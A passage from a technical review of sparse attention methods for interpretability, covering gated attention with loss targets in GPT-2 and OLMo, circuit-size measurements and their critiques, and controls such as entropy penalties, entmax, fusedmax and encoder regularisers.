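max over λ > 0, min over the model's parameters: Σ_ℓ E[open edges in layer ℓ] + λ(L_task − τ)

Here λ multiplies the loss, not the sparsity term, so a lower λ means more pressure towards sparsity. Dividing the expression by λ gives the usual form, with a penalty strength of 1/λ. Bastings and colleagues used a multiplier to hold the share of selected words at a target, whereas λ here holds the loss at a target and lets the degree of sparsity vary.

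The GPT-2 run had a target of 3.50 and a step size of 0.1 for λ. With invented values for the loss, one cycle of the adjustment could go as follows:

1. λ is 2.000 and the loss is 3.46, which is below the target. The update gives 2.000 + 0.1 × (3.46 − 3.50) = 1.996.
2. The edge count now matters slightly more relative to the loss, so training closes some gates that the model can easily do without.
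3. After many such updates the model has lost some useful edges, and the loss reaches 3.53. Each update now raises λ by 0.003.
4. The loss regains importance. Training reopens useful gates or adjusts other parameters until the loss returns to 3.50, and the cycle can start again.

In the OLMo-7B run, the pressure towards sparsity rose slowly while the loss stayed at its target. Around step 100,000 the loss spiked, and the pressure eased automatically until the model recovered.

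### What remains of the attention

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The targets allow a small drop in quality, with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 2% and 4% higher than in the original models. The sparse OLMo model scored close to the original on several standard benchmarks.

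A 64-token text has 2,080 possible edges in each GPT-2 head, because each token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens. If the percentages count only these edges, a head keeps fewer than 5 of them on average, or 0.07 per query, so at least 93% of queries keep no edge. An entropy penalty on softmax weights cannot leave a query without an edge, since even a fully collapsed head attends to one token. In OLMo's longer texts, the same calculation gives about 1.1 edges per query.

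Retraining did more than remove connections that the original models were not using. For the first version of the paper, Draye and colleagues kept only the k largest attention weights for each query in the original models. Performance fell substantially, even though keeping one weight per query leaves more edges than the gated models used.

### Smaller circuits

To measure a circuit's size, Draye and colleagues ranked the attention heads by activation patching, kept the top k, and disabled the others. They looked for the smallest k that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that requires copying an earlier sequence, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before retraining and 9 afterwards.

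They also tested IOI, a date task in which "from the year 1363 to 13" must be continued with a number above 63, and a task of choosing the right argument name for a Python function's documentation. Sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, depending on the model and task. These edges connect model components, such as two heads, whereas the penalty counts attention edges between token positions.

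The reduction in edges is much larger than the reduction in heads, but the two are closely related. Going from 61 heads to 9 cuts the number of possible pairs from 1,830 to 36, a factor of about 50, even if the remaining heads are just as densely connected.

Circuits for individual prompts shrank more than circuits for whole tasks. In the first version, the number of edges that made up 90% of the total importance fell by a factor of 50 to 100 when the researchers ranked edges separately for each prompt, and by a factor of 20 to 50 when they used one ranking for every prompt in a task. Sparse attention would therefore help less with a single description of how a model handles IOI than with an explanation of a single answer.

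That version also compared heads slightly unevenly. Draye and colleagues disabled heads in the original models by fixing their outputs at the average value, but in the sparse models by setting them to zero. Zero is a natural choice for a model whose heads are often inactive, but other work on sparse models has found that zeroing usually produces smaller circuits than averaging, so some of the difference between the models could come from the method. Draye and colleagues also published a comparison of the two ways of disabling heads.

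### A path from "large" to "small"

Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for GPT-2, because a list of heads does not show what information the heads carry. The graphs show how features inside the model influence each other and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as words about size. The team extracted the features with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using only a few active features at a time.

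In an ordinary model, a link between two features can pass through many attention heads and query–key token pairs. With sparse attention, explaining such links took 16.1 times fewer pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

One example uses the prompt *The opposite of "large" is* followed by an opening quotation mark, which the model should continue with "small". Pruning reduced the graph from 459 features to 82. Most fell into four groups, concerned with opposition, size, quotation marks and the final answer. A few attention heads connected the last quotation mark to "large" and attended to almost nothing else. Draye and colleagues traced the features that caused this attention and concluded that the heads turn a representation of "large" into one of "small".

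This explains much more than shading "large" in the prompt, because it also describes what happens to the information, and it deals more directly with contextualisation. The vectors that an attention edge connects in a late layer may still summarise many words, but the graph includes the earlier steps that produced them.

The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, though, and it can get the steps of a computation wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace the model's multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that produced the same behaviour. Sparse attention would not prevent this error, since it arises in the replacement for the MLPs.

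### Does the new circuit explain the old model?

Draye and colleagues write that they did not aim to preserve the original model's circuit. They expect retraining to reorganise the computation, and their measurements on GPT-2 show that it did. On IOI and the date task, the most important heads before and after retraining overlapped by about 40 to 50%. The attention edges overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

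The small circuits therefore describe the retrained sparse model, not the original GPT-2. A company could not explain a model already in use by retraining a copy with sparse attention and pointing to a circuit in the copy. If it deployed the sparse model instead, the circuit would describe the model that users interact with, but incompletely, because the circuits only have to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

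The closest follow-up, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour at a time. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections between components and trains a small add-on so that the model still matches its original output probabilities using only the remaining connections. It undoes any cut that lowers accuracy by more than 5 percentage points or raises perplexity on held-out text by more than 5%. Across four behaviours and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the final circuits were smaller than those from the best method without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

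Senthil Kumar then compared these circuits with the original models:

- They gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples.
- Nearly all their connections also appeared in the larger circuits found in the original models. The median was 100%, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size.
- They predicted the original model's mistakes with a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of equal size found without retraining. Only 11 of the 32 cases allowed this test.

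The last result is probably the best evidence that a circuit in a retrained model can reveal something about the original, because imitating correct answers is not enough to predict mistakes. But these models were trained specifically to match the original's outputs, and the method does not make attention between tokens sparse, so the results may not hold for the models with gates, whose training required only a similar average loss.

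A test on IOI also shows that retraining can make a model follow a published algorithm more closely. Earlier research had proposed the algorithm to explain how GPT-2 solves the task. When Senthil Kumar swapped the quantity that this algorithm assigns to certain heads, the answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases for the small retrained circuit, but in only 64.5% for the unmodified model. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism and not a reconstruction of it.

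### Readable circuits that are wrong

No independent replication of the GPT-2 and OLMo results seems to have appeared by late 2026. The most relevant criticism concerns a related approach. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with most of their parameters set to zero and found smaller circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced this main finding on two of three tasks and more weakly on the third, but also found that some of the circuits misrepresented the models.

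One circuit chose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. The full model relied on a head that attended strongly to the name, but the circuit omitted this attention pattern. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the answers were still right because the values it averaged were close to zero everywhere except at the name.

Another experiment used prompts that mention two people of opposite gender and require the model to refer to the first. A circuit could solve these by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second's. Drori used only these prompts to search for circuits, then tested the circuits on prompts with two people of the same gender. On the new prompts, the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were relying on the opposite of the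 second person's gender.

The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when", compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. Drori concluded that researchers should not aim only for small circuits and good task performance, because this can lead to attractive but misleading explanations.

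This criticism applies less directly to Draye and colleagues, who used activation patching, which measures each head's effect within the running model and then ranks the heads. Drori tested a search that adjusts which parts to keep until the circuit performs well, which gives it many chances to find a solution that the full model never used. But both studies report circuit size as a main result, and size does not show whether the circuit would fail on new prompts in the same way as the model. Testing the circuits from models with sparse attention on a new kind of prompt, as Drori did with same-gender pairs, would be a good check.

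### A network can adapt to arbitrary gates

The pattern of open gates could also be less meaningful than it looks. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter language model together with gates on its attention. Its perplexity was 48.7 with learned gates and 49.8 with random gates that never changed. When the rest of the model was frozen, learned gates did far better, with a perplexity of 37.3 compared with 46.9. Aquino-Michaels's explanation is that a model free to change can move its information to wherever the gates are open.

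Similarly, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that training attention on random words often helped as much as training it on human highlights. If a network can adapt to arbitrary gates, an open gate may show where retraining moved the information rather than a connection the task requires.

The evidence is indirect because the designs differ. Aquino-Michaels gave the gates their own parameters, and both versions performed much worse than the same model without gates (37.3). Draye and colleagues' gates share the model's queries and keys, and the loss stayed near its original level. A direct test would retrain GPT-2 with random gates that leave the same number of edges open. If its circuits became just as small, the reduction would come from having fewer edges more than from which edges stay open.

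### Short texts

The sparse GPT-2 was trained on sequences of 64 tokens, little more than a long sentence, although the original model can read 1,024. OLMo was retrained on 512 tokens, a quarter of the 2,048 it can read. Long texts might need connections that short ones do not, so the short texts could partly explain the small share of edges.

Draye and colleagues reply that circuit research normally uses short prompts, as the tasks here do. They also ran a preliminary test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a context window of 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its attention edges active, the model found a fact hidden in a long text with an accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.918 for a model with ordinary attention. On retrieving a hidden passkey, the sparse model scored 0.922 and the ordinary one 0.925.

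Sparse attention suits retrieval because the answer is in one place and a few edges can carry it. Summarising a long document or weighing conflicting statements could require many more edges. The paper lists tasks that need dense or long-range attention as future work, and its long-text experiment measured performance but not whether the circuits became easier to understand.

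## Ways to control how sparse attention becomes

A developer can change the strength of the sparsity penalty or choose a different normaliser, including one that favours whole phrases over isolated words. These controls don't determine what the encoder stores at each position, so two research groups changed the encoder to make each position's vector carry more information about its word. Their results are among the most encouraging for faithfulness, although they come from small LSTM models.

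### Choosing a penalty strength

Developers rarely have human highlights for their own texts, so they usually can't pick the λ that gives the most plausible weights, but they can measure entropy and accuracy on held-out texts. In the 2022 sweep by Nguyen and colleagues, raising λ from 0 to 0.006 lowered average entropy by about 0.17 for each 0.001 increase. Raising it from 0.006 to 0.007 lowered entropy by 0.65, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

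A sensible rule is to raise λ in small steps and stop before entropy starts to fall much faster, even if accuracy still looks fine. In that sweep, following this rule would have led to λ = 0.006, which also gave the highest AUROC. The evidence comes from only one sweep on one dataset, so the rule needs checking elsewhere.

Average entropy can also mislead because it hides differences between sentences. The average of 0.28 at λ = 0.007 could mean that every sentence had about 1.3 effective tokens, or that attention had collapsed onto one token in 70% of the sentences while the other 30% still had an entropy of 0.93, the average at the previous setting. Counting the sentences in which one token has more than, say, 95% of the weight would distinguish these cases.

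Near the threshold, the result of one run is a poor guide to the next, and even three runs may not be enough to detect the risk of collapse. If 30% of runs collapse at some λ, three runs will all avoid collapse about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), and the setting will look safe. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 3%. Entropy should also be reported for each run, because averaging a collapsed run with a normal one gives a value typical of neither.

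A λ chosen for raw entropy does not carry over to normalised entropy, because the conversion depends on text length. In a text of n tokens, a normalised entropy of 0.5 means √n effective tokens, which is about 4 for 20 tokens and 14 for 200. A developer who wants explanations of similar length for all texts should therefore monitor exp(H), the effective number of tokens.

### Schedules and entropy targets

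Both studies by Nguyen and colleagues report a single λ for each training run. A developer could instead change the pressure towards sparsity during training. One published schedule does this for Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before applying a softmax with an adjustable temperature. The weights are spread out at high temperatures and fall almost entirely on one option as the temperature nears zero. Tutek (2022), in *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, reports that the usual advice is to start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, because gradients vary too much at low temperatures.

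This schedule makes training easier, but it doesn't control the final degree of sparsity because it ends with a single choice. Tutek's thesis, which used Gumbel-softmax to select word senses, did not follow this schedule, and a temperature above zero could have left too many connections active. The experiment did not test attention as an explanation.

An entropy target would control the final degree of sparsity more directly. Bastings and colleagues adjusted λ during training to hold the share of selected words at a target, and Draye and colleagues used a similar method for the loss. With H* as the target entropy and η as the step size, the equivalent update for attention would be

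λ ← λ + η(H − H*)

Neither group applied this to the entropy of attention weights, so their results do not show how it would affect explanations. A target for average entropy also does not control how entropy varies between sentences. In the 2022 sweep, average entropy was 1.93 without a penalty and 0.93 at λ = 0.006. A model could reach almost the same average by collapsing attention on half the sentences and leaving the other half unchanged.

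An entropy limit for each text would keep the penalty from driving attention to collapse. The penalty could be λ · max(0, H − H*), which becomes zero once a text's entropy falls to H*. With H* = ln 3, or about 1.10, the penalty would stop pushing at three effective tokens. The task loss or training on other texts could still cause collapse. An experiment would need to test whether the remaining words are better ones.

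### Temperature

Temperature is the simplest setting of a normaliser. The developer divides every score by the temperature γ before applying softmax or sparsemax, and a smaller γ gives sparser weights. With softmax, the film review from earlier has 7.2 effective tokens at γ = 2, 3.5 at γ = 1 and 1.6 at γ = 0.5.

Sparsemax with temperature γ is identical to sparsegen with its parameter set to 1 − γ. Meister and colleagues used sparsegen, so they were in effect testing temperature when they found that sparser weights on IMDb tended to agree less with word importance.

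A developer can apply a temperature after training without reducing accuracy if it changes only the displayed weights. The shading will look cleaner, but under softmax the ranking of words by weight stays the same, and the displayed weights are no longer the ones the classifier used. If the temperature is part of the model during training, the model can offset it by learning larger or smaller scores.

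The initial scale of the scores can matter even more. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that dot-product attention in their bi-LSTM classifiers always converged to equal weights unless they drew the initial query values from a standard normal distribution instead of using the software's default. They suspected that the small default values had made the scores almost indistinguishable. Diffuse attention may therefore come from the initialisation, which is a good reason to check a model's entropy at λ = 0 before adding a penalty.

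### A learned exponent for each head

In a transformer, some heads may need to attend to one token and others to many. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* replaces softmax in every head with α-entmax, whose exponent α is learned separately for each head. Heads can then become sparser or stay closer to softmax. Learning α requires the derivative of the attention weights with respect to α, which the paper works out.

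If two tokens' scores differ by 1, raising the exponent α reduces the lower-scoring token's weight from 0.27 under softmax (α = 1) to 0.17 at α = 1.5 and 0 at α = 2. If the task depends on that token, training on the task loss can lower α and restore some of its weight.

Because the exponent α is trained on the task loss, it adds no constant pressure towards collapse, but collapse can still happen. Once the highest score exceeds the next by more than 1/(α − 1), one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and a small change in α doesn't alter them. That text contributes no gradient to α, so only texts whose attention hasn't collapsed can change it.

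Learned exponents also take more computation. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, researchers have proposed exact sorting-based algorithms only for α = 1.5 and α = 2. Other values need a numerical search for the threshold. The 2019 paper evaluated the method on machine translation and examined how the heads behaved, but did not test plausibility or faithfulness.

### Favouring phrases and groups

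Sparsemax treats each word separately, so it can select "band" and "playing" with quite different weights and drop a word between them. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, designed two normalisers that favour equal weights. Both choose the weights p that minimise

½‖p − z/γ‖² + λ · (structure term)

where p is non-negative and sums to 1. Without the structure term this is sparsemax. The λ here is a setting of the normaliser, not a penalty on the training loss.

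- Fusedmax uses Σ|p_{i+1} − p_i|, the sum of the differences between neighbours. It favours runs of adjacent words with equal weights.
- Oscarmax uses the larger weight of every pair of words, Σ_{i<j} max(p_i, p_j). It favours equal weights within a group, wherever the words stand in the text.

Fusedmax first smooths the scores along the sentence and then applies sparsemax. Suppose "band", "is" and "playing" have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and all the surrounding words have scores of 0. Sparsemax gives the three words weights of 0.43, 0.23 and 0.33. Fusedmax with the default λ of 0.1 first pulls all three scores to 0.73, so each word gets a third of the weight.

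Niculae and Blondel replaced softmax in existing models without redesigning them. The table gives accuracy on natural language inference (SNLI) and, for two summarisation datasets, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference texts.

| Normaliser | SNLI accuracy | ROUGE-L, DUC 2004 | ROUGE-L, Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.66 | 24.47 | 32.92 |
| Sparsemax | 82.39 | 24.96 | 33.64 |
| Fusedmax | 82.41 | 25.55 | 33.69 |
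| Oscarmax | 81.76 | 25.14 | 33.03 |

On translation between ten language pairs, every normaliser scored within one point of the best on BLEU, another overlap measure, so the main drawback was speed. Training on SNLI took about as long as before, but the translation models ran at about three quarters of the speed of softmax because part of the calculation moved from the GPU to the CPU. According to a later correction to the paper, its fast method for oscarmax is only approximate.

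The evidence for better explanations consists of examples. In one, the model has to recognise that a description of a concert where a band plays and the audience dances contradicts the sentence "No one is dancing". Niculae and Blondel note that fusedmax picks out the meaningful segment "band is playing". That segment is easy to read, but the words "attendants are dancing", also in the text, contradict the sentence much more directly, so a coherent phrase can still be the wrong reason.

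Fusedmax makes it slightly harder for attention to collapse onto a single word. If all the other scores are equal, a word well inside a sentence must score about 1.2 higher than the rest to take all the weight, compared with 1 higher under sparsemax. A model can easily learn a gap of that size.

### A fault that sparsity leaves in place

All these methods control only the attention weights. If the hidden vectors are nearly identical, attending to "wonderful" instead of "with" barely changes the task loss. Better control of λ can stop the collapse, but it can't make the choice of words meaningful.

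Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the vectors are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each hidden vector and the mean of all n vectors in the text:

conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(h_i, h̄)

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. The lowest value to expect in practice depends on the number of tokens, since n perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of 1/√n. That is 0.24 for 17 tokens and 0.02 for 1,900. Mohankumar and colleagues got similar values for random vectors, 0.25 on short film reviews and 0.02 on long hospital records. Their ordinary LSTM encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across 14 tasks.

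Attention in these models often went to punctuation. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggested that the vectors at these positions summarised the whole context.

### Training the vectors to differ

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM removes each new hidden vector's component along the mean of the previous ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder but adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5 depending on the dataset.

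The table compares the ordinary LSTM (before each arrow) with the Diversity LSTM (after it). The correlation is Pearson's r between attention and gradient importance. For the last column, annotators judged which model's shading better explained the prediction for 200 examples per dataset.

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with gradients | Preferred Diversity LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
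| SST (film reviews) | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 → 80.0 | 0.71 → 0.83 | – |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 0.55 → 0.79 | 72.3 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 62.2 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 0.59 → 0.04 | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.19 → 0.58 | 88.4 |
| bAbI 1 (questions) | 0.56 → 0.07 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 99.0 |
| CNN (questions) | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 | – |

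Both kinds of evidence mostly favour the Diversity LSTM. Shuffling its weights changed the output much more, and on several datasets removing the highest-weighted vectors reversed its decision sooner. Attention to punctuation on Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The main drawbacks were an extra setting and some loss of accuracy, including almost five percentage points on CNN.

SNLI is an important exception. Annotators preferred the new shading there, but its correlation with gradients fell, so the explanation may have become more plausible without becoming more faithful. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, where the entropy penalty had its clearest success, come from SNLI.

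On SST, a model that used no context reached 80.05% accuracy, slightly above the Diversity LSTM. So for short reviews, the Diversity LSTM may have improved attention partly by discarding context that the task hardly needed. On bAbI 1, however, the model without context reached only 42%, so the Diversity LSTM clearly still used context there.

Low conicity means that the vectors differ, but not that each one represents its own word. An encoder could store one part of a sentence summary at "with" and another at "rug". The fall in attention to punctuation suggests that this didn't usually happen, but the penalty doesn't prevent it.

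Nguyen and colleagues later described the method as a way to make attention sparse, although its penalty does not involve the attention weights. Their results support the diagnosis behind it, because plausibility fell as they added encoder layers, regardless of how they changed the weights. They concluded that future work should seek an encoder that keeps enough information to explain its decisions.

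### Tying each vector to its word

Tutek and Šnajder dealt with the link between vector and word directly. They argued that text classification gives an encoder no incentive to remember the word at each position. One remedy, tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden vector h_t and the input vector e_t of the same word:

L = L_task + (δ/T) Σ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here T is the number of tokens and δ is the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to hide 15% of the words and train the same encoder both to predict them and to classify the text.

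They tested these on bi-LSTM classifiers by shuffling the trained attention weights, which should lower performance if the weights matter. The table gives F1 with the trained weights, then the loss in percentage points after shuffling, averaged over five runs with additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
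| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Both methods made predictions depend more on the attention weights but slightly lowered F1 on most datasets. Tying also requires the hidden and input vectors to have the same length.

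A further test helps to explain why a collapsed model can stay accurate. These models have a linear classifier, so their output before conversion to a probability is

W(Σ α_i h_i) + b = Σ α_i(Wh_i + b)

where W and b are the classifier's parameters. Each term Wh_i + b is the prediction the model would make if token i had all the weight. For a neutral word, the resulting probability should be close to 0.5. In an example from the ordinary model, most words gave nearly the same probability as the complete sentence. On SST, the average for single tokens was 0.712 in the ordinary model and 0.586 with tying. If "with" alone can produce the right label, the task loss has little reason to resist collapse onto it.

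Giving the classifier access to the original word is not enough. Tutek and Šnajder also tried joining each input vector to its hidden vector, but on four of the five datasets shuffling hurt these models about as little as it hurt ordinary ones. Adding the two vectors gave comparable results, even though on SST it preserved more information about the words than tying did, so a vector can contain information about its word that the classifier doesn't rely on.

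Sensitivity to shuffling is limited evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the weights affect the output, but not that the highest weights fall on the most important words. Some of the largest drops could also have another cause. With tying and dot-product attention, equal weights reduced F1 on the Anemia records from 91.0 to 0, so the model correctly identified no positive cases. Averaging so many vectors may have moved every text to the same side of the decision boundary.

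Tutek repeated the experiments in 2022 with more types of encoder and added a rough test of plausibility, which measured the share of attention on a list of about 6,800 positive and negative words. With tying, this share rose from 25% to 38% on SST and from 26% to 46% on IMDb. Human highlights would be a better test, because the list ignores context and misses words that matter only in film reviews. Tutek also found that longer texts needed weaker regularisation, so δ, like λ, does not transfer directly between datasets.

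Adding layers removed some of the benefit of tying. In preliminary tests in 2020, shuffling lowered the ordinary SST model's score by 5.0 points with one layer and 0.7 with three. With tying, the drop shrank from 18.0 to 13.9 points on SST and from 43.3 to 21.3 on IMDb. A deeper encoder may therefore need more than the same penalty on its final vectors.

Neither group combined its method with an entropy penalty. The combination seems promising because word-specific vectors would make the task loss rise more when weight moves away from useful words, and the penalty could then remove weight from the other words. λ would still need a limit, because when one word is enough to determine the label, the task loss does not stop the penalty from removing weight from the others.

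### Comparing the controls

In the table, "retraining" means the developer has to train or fine-tune the model with the control in place. "Examples only" means the researchers showed selected attention maps without measuring explanation quality.

| Control | What it needs | Does it prevent single-word collapse? | Tested for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | Retraining, λ | No, a high λ causes it | Plausibility; correct segment in artificial tasks |
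| Entropy target or limit per text | Retraining, target | A limit per text would remove the penalty's push | Neither, as proposed here |
| Temperature | One setting; retraining optional | No | Faithfulness, in the form of sparsegen |
| Sparsemax or fixed entmax | Retraining; α for entmax | No, but adds no constant push | Faithfulness (sparsemax); communication with readers (both) |
| Learned entmax | Retraining | No | Neither |
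| Fusedmax or oscarmax | Retraining, λ | No | Examples only |
| Part-of-speech mask | Tagger; retraining optional | No | Plausibility |
| Heuristic supervision | Retraining, λ, word-weighting rule; highlights for some tasks | Discourages it if the rule favours several words | Plausibility |
| Supervision with highlights | Human highlights, retraining, λ | Discourages it if people marked several words | Both |
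| Target share of selected words | Retraining, target | Not in every text | Plausibility; communication with readers |
| Reward for spread-out attention | Retraining, λ | Discourages it | Neither |
| Gates with a loss target | Retraining, target loss | No, a token may keep one edge or none | Faithfulness, through circuit experiments |
| Conicity penalty | Retraining, λ | Not directly | Both |
| Tying or predicting hidden words | Retraining, one strength setting | Not directly | Faithfulness; plausibility with a word list |
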